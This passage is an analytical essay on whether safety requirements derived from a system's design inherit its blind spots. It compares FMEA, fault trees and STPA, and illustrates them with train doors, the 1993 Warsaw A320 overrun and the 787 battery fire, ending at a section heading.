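# Safety requirements derived from a system's own design, and the blind spots they inherit

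## What safety requirements are and where they come from

Safety engineering aims to keep technical systems from harming people, property or their surroundings. Much of the work is writing safety requirements, which are statements of what must be true to prevent a given harm. Engineers derive these requirements in different ways. For the doors of a passenger train, an engineer working from the parts list might write "the door motor shall not fail more than once in a million cycles". A colleague who began by asking what can happen to passengers might write "nobody shall fall from a moving train". Only the first requirement depends on a component that somebody has already chosen. The second comes from a harm, so it would still apply to a train with no door motors.

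RSSB, the British rail industry's safety and standards body, has published a recollection of one such train, the class 312, whose passengers opened the door by letting down a window and reaching for a handle on the outside of the carriage. The doors had no central locking, and many people died, often by falling from moving trains. A study of motor failure rates would not have revealed those deaths. Even a motor that never fails offers little protection if the controller signals it to open the door while the train is at full speed.

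Critics of design-based analysis, including the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, argue more generally that an analyst who derives safety requirements from a design inherits its designers' omissions.

### The terms, applied to a door

A loss is an outcome that the people affected by a system regard as unacceptable. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for practising analysts, include a failed mission, a damaged reputation and a leak of sensitive information. For the door, the obvious loss is a passenger's death or injury.

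A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For example, a doorway standing open while a train is moving is a hazard, even though it hurts nobody if the carriage is empty. Leveson and Thomas explain the distinction between a hazard and a loss using a nuclear plant, whose engineers cannot control the wind, and perhaps not the position of the nearest city, but can control whether radioactive material gets out. They also insist that a hazard must not name a component. "Brake failure", "hydraulic leak" and, in the train example, "the door motor fails" are causes of hazards, and an analyst who starts by listing such causes can easily overlook less obvious ones later.

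The environment is the part of the world in which the system acts and where its effects matter. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) gives the example of a lift controller, whose environment includes the shaft, the winding gear, the doors, the buttons and the passengers. Requirements describe this environment, and Jackson holds that people can state them without mentioning the machine. Pamela Zave, who developed the idea with Jackson, goes further and says that where requirements are concerned, the environment "is the only thing". A safety requirement is therefore a condition on the environment that must hold to prevent a loss. Leveson and Thomas derive safety requirements by negating hazards, which for a train door gives "no doorway shall stand open while the train is moving".

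What counts as the environment depends on what is being built. Jackson puts the lift's motor in the environment because he is describing how to build software. A train builder would treat the door motor as part of the machine. Leveson and Thomas draw the boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. This rule is practical, but two teams working on the same train could apply it differently.

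A specification describes what the machine must do, using only what it can sense and control. The door controller's specification might read "while the speed signal is above zero, do not send the open command". The controller cannot sense or control whether a passenger falls, so the specification protects passengers only if certain environment assumptions also hold. These are statements about the world, such as "the speed signal reads zero only when the train has stopped". Some requirements have no adequate specification. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. An ordinary lift cannot tell one passenger from another, so no program can meet this requirement.

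A safety requirement is domain-derived if an analyst reaches it from losses and facts about the environment. It is design-derived if the analyst reaches it by asking how the parts, functions or tasks listed in a design could go wrong.

A blind spot is a path to a loss that the design's model of the world omits, so people working only from that model don't look for it. Train doors, for example, have an interlock, a circuit that keeps the train from leaving until the doors register as closed. If a drawing shows a door as either open or closed, closed looks safe. But doors can register as closed with something caught in them. RSSB's *Trap and drag incidents* includes cases involving coats, a hand, a walking stick, an umbrella and a dog lead. After three accidents in north London in 2022, Britain's rail accident investigators advised that drivers should trust a final look at the doors over the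 interlock, because interlocks are poor at detecting small objects. The rail industry knows about this hazard, but it remains a blind spot for an analyst who has only the two-state drawing.

### Three methods and what each needs

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst works from a description of the design and lists each component, the ways it can fail and the effects of each failure. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes a train door, for which the list would begin with a controller, an actuator, the door itself and a sensor. FMEA grew out of military and aerospace reliability work, though accounts of when it began differ. According to IEEE's *Failure Mode Effect & Criticality Analysis (FMECA)*, a version that also ranks failures by how critical they are goes back to a US military procedure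 of 1949. According to *Recommended Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Practices for Non-Automobile Applications* (2001), from the engineering society SAE, formal methods date from the aerospace industry of the early 1960s. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner credit NASA in 1971, but that seems too late, because SAE had published a procedure by 1967.

Fault tree analysis (FTA) works backward from one bad event. The analyst traces the combinations of faults that could cause it, joining them with AND and OR gates, and so needs both a chosen event and a description of the design. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories with devising the technique around 1961 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile; Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety* gives the year as 1962. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002),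 NASA gave up quantitative risk analysis because an early Apollo calculation produced such poor odds of success, and relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is the newest of the three. It rests on an accident model that Leveson published in 2004 in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. The analyst starts from losses and hazards, draws a control structure (a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up), and asks how each control action could be unsafe. This requires a list of losses from the system's stakeholders and at least a rough idea of who controls what. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) emphasizes that STPA can begin when the system is still a concept, while the older techniques need a fairly detailed schematic.

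In security, a threat model is a structured account of who might attack a system, what they want and how they could get it. In AI development, an evaluation suite is the set of tests a developer or assessor runs on a model before or after release. Both involve the same choice of starting point. A security team can begin with a diagram of its software or with an attacker's aims, and an AI developer can begin with a list of the model's abilities or with the harms people fear.

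### The claim, strong and weak

The strong form of the claim is that design-derived analysis cannot find certain hazards, however good the analyst and however long the parts list. Leveson and Thomas make a similar argument, writing that splitting a system into parts and studying them separately "cannot identify" causes of accidents such as wrong software requirements and flaws in the overall design.

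The weak form is that analysts who start from the design find such hazards less often. Leveson is closer to this form in her 2004 paper, where she writes that an accident model may act as a filter that biases people towards certain events and conditions. Leveson and Thomas also leave room for the weak form. They grant that the assumptions behind the older methods were true, or close enough, for electromechanical systems, and describe the approach as "no longer as effective" for today's more complex systems.

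A single FMEA that finds a supposedly unfindable hazard doesn't necessarily refute the strong form, because analysts bring knowledge from outside the documents. Anyone who has ridden a train, for example, knows that coats can get caught in doors. The strong form is therefore much easier to defend as a claim about what follows from a given description than as a prediction about what experienced people will miss. One counterexample can't refute the weak form, but testing it requires counting hazards, and people can argue at length about what counts as one hazard. For a company choosing a method, the weak form is probably the one worth resolving.

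Starting from harm is not enough to identify every safety requirement. Suppose the sensor that reports a train door closed and the door's emergency release share a power supply, so that one blown fuse disables both. Somebody has to read the wiring diagram to find this problem, because it can't be inferred from the requirement that "nobody shall fall from a moving train".

### Where an analysis starts and what it takes as given

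Few methods in use derive safety requirements from a single source. Under the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* (1980), analysts find failure modes directly from the design by examining block diagrams and schematics. But they must also describe the conditions the equipment will meet in each phase of a mission, and rank every failure on a scale whose worst category includes failures that may cause death. They therefore consider both the environment and harm, but they consider harm only after identifying a failure that could cause it.

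Fault trees combine the sources in the opposite order, starting with the harm and working down to the design. Boeing asks its analysts to learn how crews will fly and maintain the aircraft, how experienced those crews will be and what they will do in an emergency. But an analysis that starts with harm can easily return to component failures, as an example in Boeing's guidance shows. For a lawnmower, Boeing considers injury to the operator and then a thrown blade that kills a passer-by, but suggests that the event at the top of the tree would more likely be "loss of blade retaining nut". Leveson and Thomas would reject that event because it is a component-level cause.

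STPA also depends on a picture of the system, since someone has to draw the control structure and decide whose losses to list. The list may omit losses to people who take no part in that decision, such as a resident beside the track.

Large projects often combine methods. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) describes the safety work on a Korean reactor protection system, the equipment that shuts a reactor down in an emergency. The team identified the hazards that software could contribute to by reviewing an FMEA of the whole system. It then applied HAZOP, a method in which a group works through deviations from intended behaviour using standard prompts, and finished with fault trees on the parts of the software that looked weak. This analysis can be described by where it started and what it took as given at each step, but it can't usefully be classed as design-derived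 or domain-derived.

An analyst's starting assumptions can exclude whole families of accidents from the analysis. Teikari gives the example of a fault tree whose ground rules assume, "rather unwisely", that a nuclear plant always has external power. The tree therefore omits every accident that begins with the loss of both the grid and the emergency supply, even if the rest of it is flawless. The Department of Defense's 1980 procedure excludes software in a single sentence. It requires analysts to list the items they omitted and give a reason for each, which is useful for known omissions, but analysts cannot list a blind spot that nobody has thought of. Leveson and Thomas try to assume less. They write that analysts using STPA cannot assume that the specified functions are safe, that operators will behave as expected, or that the requirements themselves are correct.

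### What could count as evidence

A hazard does not follow from a system description that has no term for some part of the path to that hazard. Logic alone cannot establish how often this omission matters in practice, because analysts know things that their drawings leave out.

In comparative experiments, researchers give the same system to groups using different methods and count the requirements each group produces. The result depends on who takes part and how the researchers count, and the longer list may still omit the requirement that would have prevented harm. Trials with hidden flaws come closer to what a railway operator would want to know. The organisers choose a system with a known flaw and see which analysts find it without telling them what it is. Each trial covers only flaws the organisers already know about.

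Accident investigations can show which path to a loss an earlier analysis missed, and sometimes why. They cannot show how often such analyses succeed, because an accident prevented by a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is never investigated. Security threat modelling tests an analysis for omissions more severely than accidental failures do, because attackers deliberately look for what the designers left out.

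For AI systems, surveys of evaluation suites can show how developers choose their tests and which harms have no test. Failures found after testing can show what the tests missed. Such a failure is evidence of a blind spot inherited from the system's design only if the tests missed it because the requirements were derived from that design. A small budget or a badly run test will often explain the miss just as well.

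## The logical case: what a design description leaves out

A machine can fully meet its specification and still hurt people. Jackson explains this with three kinds of statement and one line of logic, and most of the theoretical argument against design-derived requirements depends on that line.

Call the requirement R, the specification S and the environment assumptions E. The three fit together when

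E, S ⊢ R

which means that anyone who accepts E and S can deduce R from them without knowing anything else about the environment. If the deduction relies on tyres gripping tarmac, for example, then E has to include a statement that tyres grip tarmac. This is why Jackson rejects the looser formula "if E and S, then R". Unless it were true by logic alone, that "if" would be a further claim about the world, and somebody would have to check it.

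E describes the environment as it will be once the machine is running, so it is partly a forecast, and E is false if that forecast is wrong. Jackson warns that new systems can change traffic patterns and people's habits in ways that are very hard to predict.

### Why testing the machine cannot expose a false assumption

A specification may mention only events and states that the machine and the environment share. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, show why with a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying. The turnstile's electronics can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and can lock or unlock it, but they cannot detect a visitor going through. A programmer therefore cannot implement "entries shall never exceed payments" as it stands.

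Jackson and Zave require a specification to mention only shared events, constrain only events that the machine controls, and depend only on what has already happened. A machine controlling a turnstile cannot make visitors insert coins, so it has to keep the barrier locked until they do. That keeps out non-payers only if nobody can push a locked barrier and nobody can enter without pushing it. Both conditions are facts about the turnstile, so they belong in E.

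The restriction lets programmers check their work against S without knowing anything about zoos, but it also limits what the check can show. Every such test involves only shared events, whereas E concerns the link between those events and the rest of the world. On a test bench, an engineer can set a train's speed signal to zero, request the doors and confirm that they open. The result will be the same whether, in service, a zero signal comes from a stationary train or from a broken sensor on a moving one. A machine can satisfy S whether or not E is true, so passing the test doesn't show that E is true.

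A proof that a system meets its requirements can also rest on a false description of the environment, E. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) divides checking into verification and validation. Verification checks whether the program satisfies the specification S, and whether S satisfies the requirements R, given E. Validation checks whether the engineers have found all the relevant requirements and all the relevant facts about the environment. A false E can pass both verification steps because the second step takes E as a premise. *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis* (Atlee, Berry and colleagues, 2020), from a University of Waterloo course, adds a check that E and S do not contradict each other, since a contradiction would entail any requirement, but E can be consistent with S and still be false.

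Testing the whole system in its real environment can expose a false E. For instance, landing an aircraft on a flooded runway tests R directly. But someone must first think of flooding the runway, and they won't get that idea from S.

### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw. Two of the 70 people on board died. The accident has become a standard example of a false E. Jackson used it in a book published in 1995, according to van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, and Atlee and colleagues were still teaching it in 2020. It concerns reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing and which the software keeps locked in the air. Their version comes down to four statements:

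- R: reverse thrust is available when and only when the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- S: reverse thrust is available when and only when the wheel sensors send pulses.
- E1: the sensors send pulses when and only when the wheels are turning.
- E2: the wheels are turning when and only when the aircraft is moving on the runway.

R follows validly from the premises, which link reverse thrust to pulses, pulses to turning wheels, and turning wheels to movement on the runway. But a tyre can aquaplane on standing water, sliding on a film of water without turning. The aircraft is then moving on the runway while its wheels are not turning, so E2 is false. The sensors send no pulses, so the software follows S and keeps reverse thrust locked when R requires it to be available.

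In the phrase "when and only when", the "only when" half protects against reverse thrust in flight, and the "when" half protects against an aircraft that cannot stop. If the designers had required only that reverse thrust be available *only* when the aircraft is on the runway, an aquaplaning aircraft with no reverse thrust would have satisfied the requirement. A team that thinks of the lock purely as protection in flight could leave out the "when" half without making any false assumptions.

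The aircraft's actual logic differed from the textbook's. According to Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the thrust reversers did not depend on wheel pulses. They needed weight on the shock-absorbing struts of both main landing gears, and compressing each strut took at least 6,300 kg. The ground spoilers, wing panels that extend after landing to help the aircraft stop, needed either the same weight on both struts or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides.

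The wheel brakes had their own condition, on which the report contradicts itself. In its description of the system, the brakes depended on a reference speed calculated by their own computer, but in its account of the landing, they depended first on the struts and then on a wheel speed of 72 knots. *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2018) gives a third version, in which the software needed both the weight and the wheel speed before it would treat the aircraft as landed.

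The reversers stayed locked because of the way the aircraft touched down, rather than because of the water. Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew came in about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked right against a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. At that speed the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight, and the left strut did not compress until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers then deployed, and the wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment.

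Water affected the braking. The Main Commission concluded that the aircraft aquaplaned, probably from the start of the rollout. Aquaplaning may also be why the wheel-speed condition did not release the spoilers sooner.

A rough calculation suggests that the delay mattered. The aircraft slowed at an average of about 2.1 metres per second squared during the rollout. If it had slowed at that rate from its first touch, at 170 knots, it would have stopped about 2,590 metres along the runway, with about 200 metres to spare. The estimate is optimistic, because wheels with little weight on them brake poorly.

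The example keeps the same structure when rewritten with the real logic. The false assumption becomes "both struts carry the load when and only when the aircraft is on the runway". This version is arguably more instructive because it shows how vague "on the runway" is. For nine seconds the aircraft's right wheels were down while its wings still carried much of its weight. The pilots thought they had landed, but the software's criterion for landing had not been met. Thomas reports that Airbus later lowered the threshold from 6.3 tonnes to 2 tonnes. That should make the assumption false less often, though the aircraft would still depend on it.

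The Warsaw accident is weaker evidence about methods of analysis. The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause. The crew landed with a tailwind well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit, when they could still have abandoned the landing. The Commission also considered the braking logic a factor in what the crew could do, found that they could not override the lock, and recommended that Airbus consider an emergency override. It did not examine how Airbus had arrived at the strut condition, so the accident illustrates a false assumption but does not show that a design-based analysis produced it.

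### Four routes from an incomplete design to an incomplete requirement

*The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It*, a set of lecture slides, traces errors in requirements to situations that somebody misunderstood or that nobody mentioned. For an analyst who works from a design, these two sources can be divided into four routes to error, which do not all support the same version of the claim.

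A design description sometimes lacks a term for the hazard. Jackson and Zave define an entry to the zoo as an event in which a visitor pushes the barrier fully home. By this definition, a visitor who climbs over the barrier has not entered, so the requirement that entries never exceed payments holds however many people climb over. Jackson gives a similar example about a warehouse. If "stock" means everything delivered minus everything sent out, nobody can state that a thief has taken something without a separate term for the number of items actually on the shelves.

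The logical argument supports the strong claim that design-derived analysis cannot find certain hazards. An argument whose premises mention only coins, pushes and locks cannot establish anything in particular about fences, because replacing "fences" with "balloons" throughout would leave it just as good. However, this proof applies only to the description, and an analyst who has watched teenagers at a zoo knows more than the description contains.

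An omission can also carry over into the safety requirements when the designers treat an assumption as a fact. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that operated the valve. Jackson blames the lack of a clear definition of "valve shut", which made it easy to confuse the valve with its electromagnet. An analyst who accepted the label on the panel might have asked what would happen if the indicator failed, but that question would have missed the problem because the indicator was working.

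Here the evidence favours the weak claim, that design-derived analysis finds such hazards less often. An analyst who starts from a design can still question E. One who never does will not find the error, because no valid deduction from a consistent set of premises can show that one of them is false. Van Lamsweerde describes obstacle analysis, in which the analyst negates an assumption and looks for conditions that would make the negation true. For example, asking how an aircraft could be moving without its wheels turning soon leads to water, ice and jammed brakes. Anyone can do this with an assumption that has been written down, but the designers may never have noticed they were making one.

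Some hazards come from the way parts interact, not from a fault in any one of them. In *Problems, Solutions and Requirements*, Jackson (2008) retells a story about a car with an improved parking brake, which the driver set with a button and which released automatically when the driver pressed the accelerator. A test driver stopped in front of the factory gates, set the brake and got out to open them. The brake released and the car moved. Van Lamsweerde analyses a similar brake, which releases when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to leave. The engine also speeds up when the air conditioning starts, which is very likely on a hot day, so the brake can release at the wrong time even though both it and the air conditioning are working correctly.

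Thomas makes the same argument about Warsaw. He lists checks on individual parts, such as making sensors redundant, simulating the failure of one sensor and timing the software's response, and argues that none of them would reveal the problem. The argument seems right, but the list may not be an accurate history of the A320. Thomas gives no source for it, and in his notes on it he quotes a report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory about the touchdown sensors of a different vehicle.

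Whether interactions support the strong claim depends on what counts as "design-derived". An analyst who examines one part at a time, assuming that the others work as intended, cannot find a hazard that arises when every part works as intended. The full design of the car, however, includes both the brake and the air conditioning, so an analyst could find the hazard by comparing them. But a design with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, which is too many to discuss in a meeting. For design-based analysis as a whole, interactions are therefore an argument for the weak claim.

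Finally, people may use a system for something outside its stated purpose. Easterbrook imagines a password system that works well in an office, where staff can remember their passwords and keep them secret. In a care home for elderly people it fails completely, because residents who cannot remember their passwords share them. Even the intended users can behave differently from what the designers expected. Jackson's 2008 talk describes a hospital emergency department where logging in took 15 to 30 seconds. Staff logged in once at the start of a shift and then used whichever computer was free, under whatever name was already logged in, so the system did not meet the requirement to record who had done what.

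A task breakdown written for the office has no entry for the care home, so the strong claim holds for anything derived from that document. But this is a poor argument for starting from harm, because a requirement written that way, such as "No unauthorised person shall enter", does not mention care homes either. An analyst using either method needs to know who will actually use the system, and can fail to find out.

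### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a system has 100 hazards and its designers have overlooked 10 of them. A reviewer who searches independently of the designers, with a 70% chance of finding each hazard, will on average find 7 of those 10 and miss 3. A reviewer who only checks the designers' list, however carefully, will miss all 10. These figures and the other cases in the table are illustrative.

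| Who looks for hazards | Hazards left, on average |
|---|---|
| The designers alone | 10 |
| The designers, then a reviewer who works only from their list | 10 |
| The designers, then a reviewer who finds 20% of what they missed | 8 |
| The designers, then one independent reviewer | 3 |
| The designers, then two independent reviewers | 0.9 |
| One independent reviewer without the designers' list | 30 |

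If the designers miss *m* hazards and a reviewer has a probability *q* of finding each one, *m*(1 − *q*) remain unfound on average. The strong claim is that *q* is zero for some hazards when the reviewer works from the design, and the weak claim is that *q* is lower than it would be for a reviewer who started from something else. A reviewer's overall success rate is weak evidence about *q*. If there are 100 hazards and the designers knew about 90, a reviewer who finds 70 may have found only hazards the designers knew about.

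Assuming full independence is probably optimistic, since experiments have found separate teams making the same mistakes. In the last row of the table, an independent reviewer who discards the designers' list does three times worse than the designers did alone. The arithmetic therefore supports adding a different starting point, but gives no reason to abandon the design-based one.

### Hazards that exist only because of the design

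Analysis that starts from harm can miss hazards that do not exist until engineers make particular design choices. Thomas describes a battery fire on a Boeing 787. One computer was supposed to detect smoke in the battery bay and vent it by opening valves and running fans. But the power management system detected that the battery was discharging rapidly and began to shut down electronics, including the ventilation computer, and smoke reached the cabin. The US National Transportation Safety Board, whose findings Thomas quotes, traced the fire to a short circuit inside one lithium-ion cell, which overheated and set off neighbouring cells. It faulted Boeing for leaving out design requirements to limit the worst effects of such a short circuit.

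Thomas uses the case to criticise part-by-part analysis, because both computers did what their specifications required. But the case is also a problem for anyone who hopes to derive requirements from harms alone. An analyst could write "no smoke shall reach the cabin" before anybody had chosen a battery. But the analyst has to know that the aircraft will carry lithium-ion cells to learn that one cell can ignite the next, and someone has to read the design to learn that a draining battery will switch off the ventilation.

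Safety features can create hazards too. In 2008 a Learjet 60 burst its tyres while taking off in South Carolina, and the pilots tried to stop. According to Thomas, the burst tyres damaged the sensors that detect whether the aircraft is on the ground. The computer therefore treated the aircraft as airborne, kept the thrust reversers locked and increased thrust. Four people died. Without a lock on reverse thrust, the accident could not have happened in this way.

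Under DO-178C, the standard that developers of airliner software normally follow, a requirement is "derived" if it comes from a design decision rather than from a higher-level requirement. Developers must send derived requirements to the engineers who assess safety. "Shut down electronics when the battery drains rapidly" could be a derived requirement. It looks sensible to a team designing a power system, but a safety assessor can ask what else will lose power.

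The line between requirement and design can also move. Whalen, Murugesan and Heimdahl (2012) point out in *Your what is my how* that engineers build systems in layers, so a design choice at one level becomes a requirement at the level below. If a train builder chooses to open the doors with electric motors, that choice is a requirement for the company that supplies the motors. Whalen and colleagues criticise Jackson's model for ignoring these layers, and observe that many projects start in the middle, with an existing component that everything else has to fit. Engineers on such a project cannot finish the safety requirements before choosing the parts.

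### Developing requirements and design together

Nuseibeh (2001), in *Weaving together requirements and architecture*, turns this into a recommended way of working. In the "twin peaks" model, a team develops requirements and architecture (the overall structure of the software) at the same time, alternating between them to add detail to both. Nuseibeh argues that an existing architecture can rule out some requirements, that users often discover what they want only when they see a prototype, and that many projects consist largely of choosing among products already on sale. Taylor (2001) goes further, suggesting that people may be unable to develop good requirements until they have an architecture.

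Neither author is writing mainly about safety. Nuseibeh is concerned with incremental development and fast delivery, and he supports the model with experience on industrial projects rather than measurements. Still, the objection seems correct about the order of work. The battery fire is a good example of a hazard that nobody could have analysed fully at the start.

It weakens the argument about omissions much less. Nuseibeh keeps the problem description separate from the solution description, even while a team is writing both. Easterbrook likewise says that separating them does not commit anyone to a particular order. A domain-derived requirement only has to be reached independently of a particular design, which can happen at any point in the project. The danger arises when the team describes the problem in terms copied from the solution, as when "the aircraft is on the runway" becomes "both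 struts are carrying the load".

### Mistakes in the model of the world

An analyst who starts from the environment must decide how much of it to include, because the world has no natural stopping point. Jackson admits that the considerations relevant to a statement about the environment are "unbounded", and that any general statement about it may have unlimited exceptions. Jackson and Zave make fun of the problem with the example of a zoo turnstile. They ask whether the requirement is about the turnstile, admitting visitors or the zoo's profits, and whether the software developers could recommend selling the land. Their answer is to write down which events the requirement concerns, which makes the boundary explicit but still leaves someone to choose it.

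The parking brake shows how easily that choice can go wrong. Van Lamsweerde reports Jackson's advice to limit the investigation to the subject matter of the problem, so that engineers working on a handbrake need not worry about the car's dampers. By the same reasoning they could ignore its air conditioning, but Van Lamsweerde concedes that the scope has to include it even though it seems totally unrelated. A team that followed the advice would have left the hazard outside the boundary it drew around the environment. STPA is open to a similar mistake because it also relies on a model that somebody has drawn.

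A description of the environment can also be wrong about the things it includes. In the textbook version of Warsaw, the example most often used to recommend careful study of the environment, the engineers were wrong about E2, a statement about wheels and runways. Jackson's formula will not correct such a mistake, but it does require engineers to write the assumption down, where a pilot or a tyre specialist might read it and object.

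Jackson himself later made a good argument for starting from the design. In the 2008 talk, he argues that engineers remember lessons best when the lessons belong to a particular kind of product or component. In early Comet airliners, for example, metal fatigue cracks started at the corners of the windows. An engineer working through the parts of a pressurised fuselage can recall that lesson on reaching the windows, which Jackson considers easier than starting from "passengers shall not die" and having to recall a general principle about fatigue at the right moment.

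This advantage depends on what Jackson calls normal design, in which engineers build a familiar kind of product out of familiar kinds of parts. The opposite is radical design, in which the designer has never seen such a device before. Jackson classes the Comet as radical because it was a pressurised jet that flew at 500 miles per hour. Its designers also had a parts list, but nobody yet knew which failure to list for the windows.

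## How FMEA and STPA derive requirements from the same system

An automatic train door is simple enough to analyse in full with both FMEA and STPA. This one has five parts: a controller that sends the commands "open" and "close", an actuator (a motor and its linkage) that moves the door, the door itself, a sensor that reports the door's position, and an emergency signal from a heat detector in the carriage ceiling. The controller also receives signals from other equipment showing whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform and whether anyone is in the doorway. The controller opens the door when the train is stopped and either the train is at a platform or the emergency signal is on. Otherwise it keeps the door shut.

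The system is adapted from one that Thomas (2013) used to explain STPA in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*. Leveson supervised that thesis, so the STPA half of the comparison comes from people with a stake in the method. The heat detector and the FMEA scores below are illustrative.

### FMEA: parts, failures and scores

An FMEA team agrees on ground rules, draws a block diagram and writes down what each component is for. Beside each function it lists the failure modes, with their causes and effects. Pandey, Panchangam and Smith (2013), in *Safety Analysis of Automatic Door Operation for Metro Train*, did this for the door control unit of an Indian metro train. They brainstormed with industry experts and filled in separate worksheets for the whole system, its subsystems and its components. Teikari points out that FMEA gives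 no guidance on finding failure modes, so teams usually brainstorm, and the quality of the list depends on who takes part.

To decide which failures to deal with first, the team gives each one three ratings and multiplies them to get a risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Severity is how bad the effect would be, occurrence is how likely the failure is, and detection is how likely the failure is to escape notice until it does harm. A higher rating is always worse, so a high detection rating means that the failure is hard to detect. On the severity scale that Pandey and colleagues give, 1 is a minor nuisance, 4 is a loss of function and 5 is a safety catastrophe. With five-point scales throughout, four rows for the train door might look like this:

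| Part and function | Failure mode and cause | Effect | RPN | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency signal: reports excessive heat | Stays off in a hot carriage; broken wire | Door stays shut on a stopped train | 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 | The circuit shall carry current at all times, and the controller shall treat a loss of current as an emergency |
| Position sensor: reports whether the door is closed | Reports "closed" while the door is ajar; stuck switch | Train leaves with an open doorway | 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 | Two independent switches shall agree before the controller reports the door closed |
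| Controller: commands the door | Sends "open" unprompted; short circuit in an output transistor | Door opens while the train is moving | 5 × 1 × 5 = 25 | A separate speed circuit shall cut power to the motor while the train is moving |
| Actuator: moves the door | Does not move; broken motor winding | Passengers have to use another door | 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 | A hand-operated release shall open the door without the motor |

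All four requirements are design-derived and sensible. The live circuit makes a broken wire obvious immediately, though it doesn't prevent the break. If the detection rating falls from 5 to 1, the score falls from 50 to 10. But a broken wire will now open the door of any train standing between stations. A careful team would notice this problem, because "comes on without any heat" is the signal's other obvious failure mode and needs its own row.

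The scores are less convincing than the rows. The controller failure gets 25 and the actuator failure gets 24, although one can make passengers fall from a moving train and the other mostly means they have to use the next door. The ratings are ranks, but multiplying them treats a severity of 4 as twice as bad as a severity of 2. On five-point scales, the 125 possible combinations of ratings produce only 30 different scores. In a ten-point example from Pandey and colleagues, a failure rated 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection scores 40, while one rated 2, 5 and 10 scores 100, yet they consider the first more critical. They advise looking at severity first, then at severity multiplied by occurrence.

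It is also unclear what score should require action. *FMECA Assessment for Railway Safety Critical Systems*, a study of train heating and ventilation, notes that the literature contains little on where to set the threshold between negligible and critical failures.

### STPA: losses, hazards and commands

An STPA analyst begins without the parts list. Thomas names three losses for the door: somebody falls out of the train, a closing door hits somebody, or somebody is trapped inside during an emergency. They lead to three hazards:

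- H1: the doors close on a person in the doorway.
- H2: the doors are open when the train is moving or not in a station.
- H3: passengers or staff cannot get out during an emergency.

Negating the hazards gives the first safety requirements, such as "passengers and staff shall be able to get out during an emergency". These are domain-derived, but they already assume that the train has doors.

The analyst then draws the control structure, with the controller at the top. Its commands run down through the actuator to the door, and the sensor's reports run back up. The train's motion, its position at the platform and the emergency signal enter from the side. Leveson and Thomas stress that the diagram shows functions, so an arrow represents information that one element can send to another, not necessarily a wire. Thomas notes that the results apply equally to a guard who works the doors by hand.

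Next, the analyst asks when it would be hazardous to withhold each command, give it, mistime it, or apply it for too long or too short a time. The entries below follow Thomas's analysis.

| Command | Withheld | Given | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Train stopped in an emergency (H3); door has closed on a person (H1) | Train moving, or stopped away from a platform (H2) | Before the train stops (H2); late in an emergency (H3) | Door stops opening too soon in an emergency (H3) |
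| Close | Train about to leave (H2) | Person in the doorway (H1); evacuation under way (H3) | Before passengers have finished boarding (H1); after the train has started (H2) | Door stops before it is fully closed (H2) |

Each entry is an unsafe control action, which the analyst turns into a constraint on the controller. For example, if the controller could fail to give the "open" command in an emergency, or give it too late, the constraint is "when there is an emergency, the controller shall command the door open within X seconds of the train stopping". Engineers then set X.

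Thomas breaks each situation into variables, such as the train's motion and whether there is an emergency, and works through every combination of their values so that the search depends less on inspiration. He uses three variables with two values each for giving the "open" command, which makes eight combinations. For withholding the command, he adds whether somebody is in the doorway, which makes sixteen. Some differences between combinations don't affect the answer, so his tables need only five and six rows, respectively.

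He also states the relation between hazards and requirements as logic. For a given command and situation, let P be true if giving the command causes a hazard, N be true if withholding it causes a hazard, and R be true if the controller must give it. Then

P ⇒ not R

N ⇒ R

If P and N are both true, no value of R satisfies both lines, so no door controller can resolve the conflict. In a fire on a moving train, for example, opening the door risks a fall, but keeping it shut traps people with the fire. Thomas instead considers using other parts of the train, by applying the brakes and letting passengers escape into the next carriage.

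A fire on a train stopped between stations is arguably also a conflict, because H2 covers any open door away from a station. Thomas marks "open" as safe in that case because passengers need to evacuate. That is probably right in most places, but less clearly so on a viaduct or beside a live rail.

The last step is to look for causes, which Leveson and Thomas divide into reasons a controller might give an unsafe command and reasons a safe command might have no effect. The second group includes broken parts and parts that work as designed but in the wrong conditions. Thomas lists an actuator disabled by the fire itself as one cause of a door not opening on command. This leads to a requirement to build and place the actuator so that it can withstand a fire.

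### Smoke in a carriage with no failed parts

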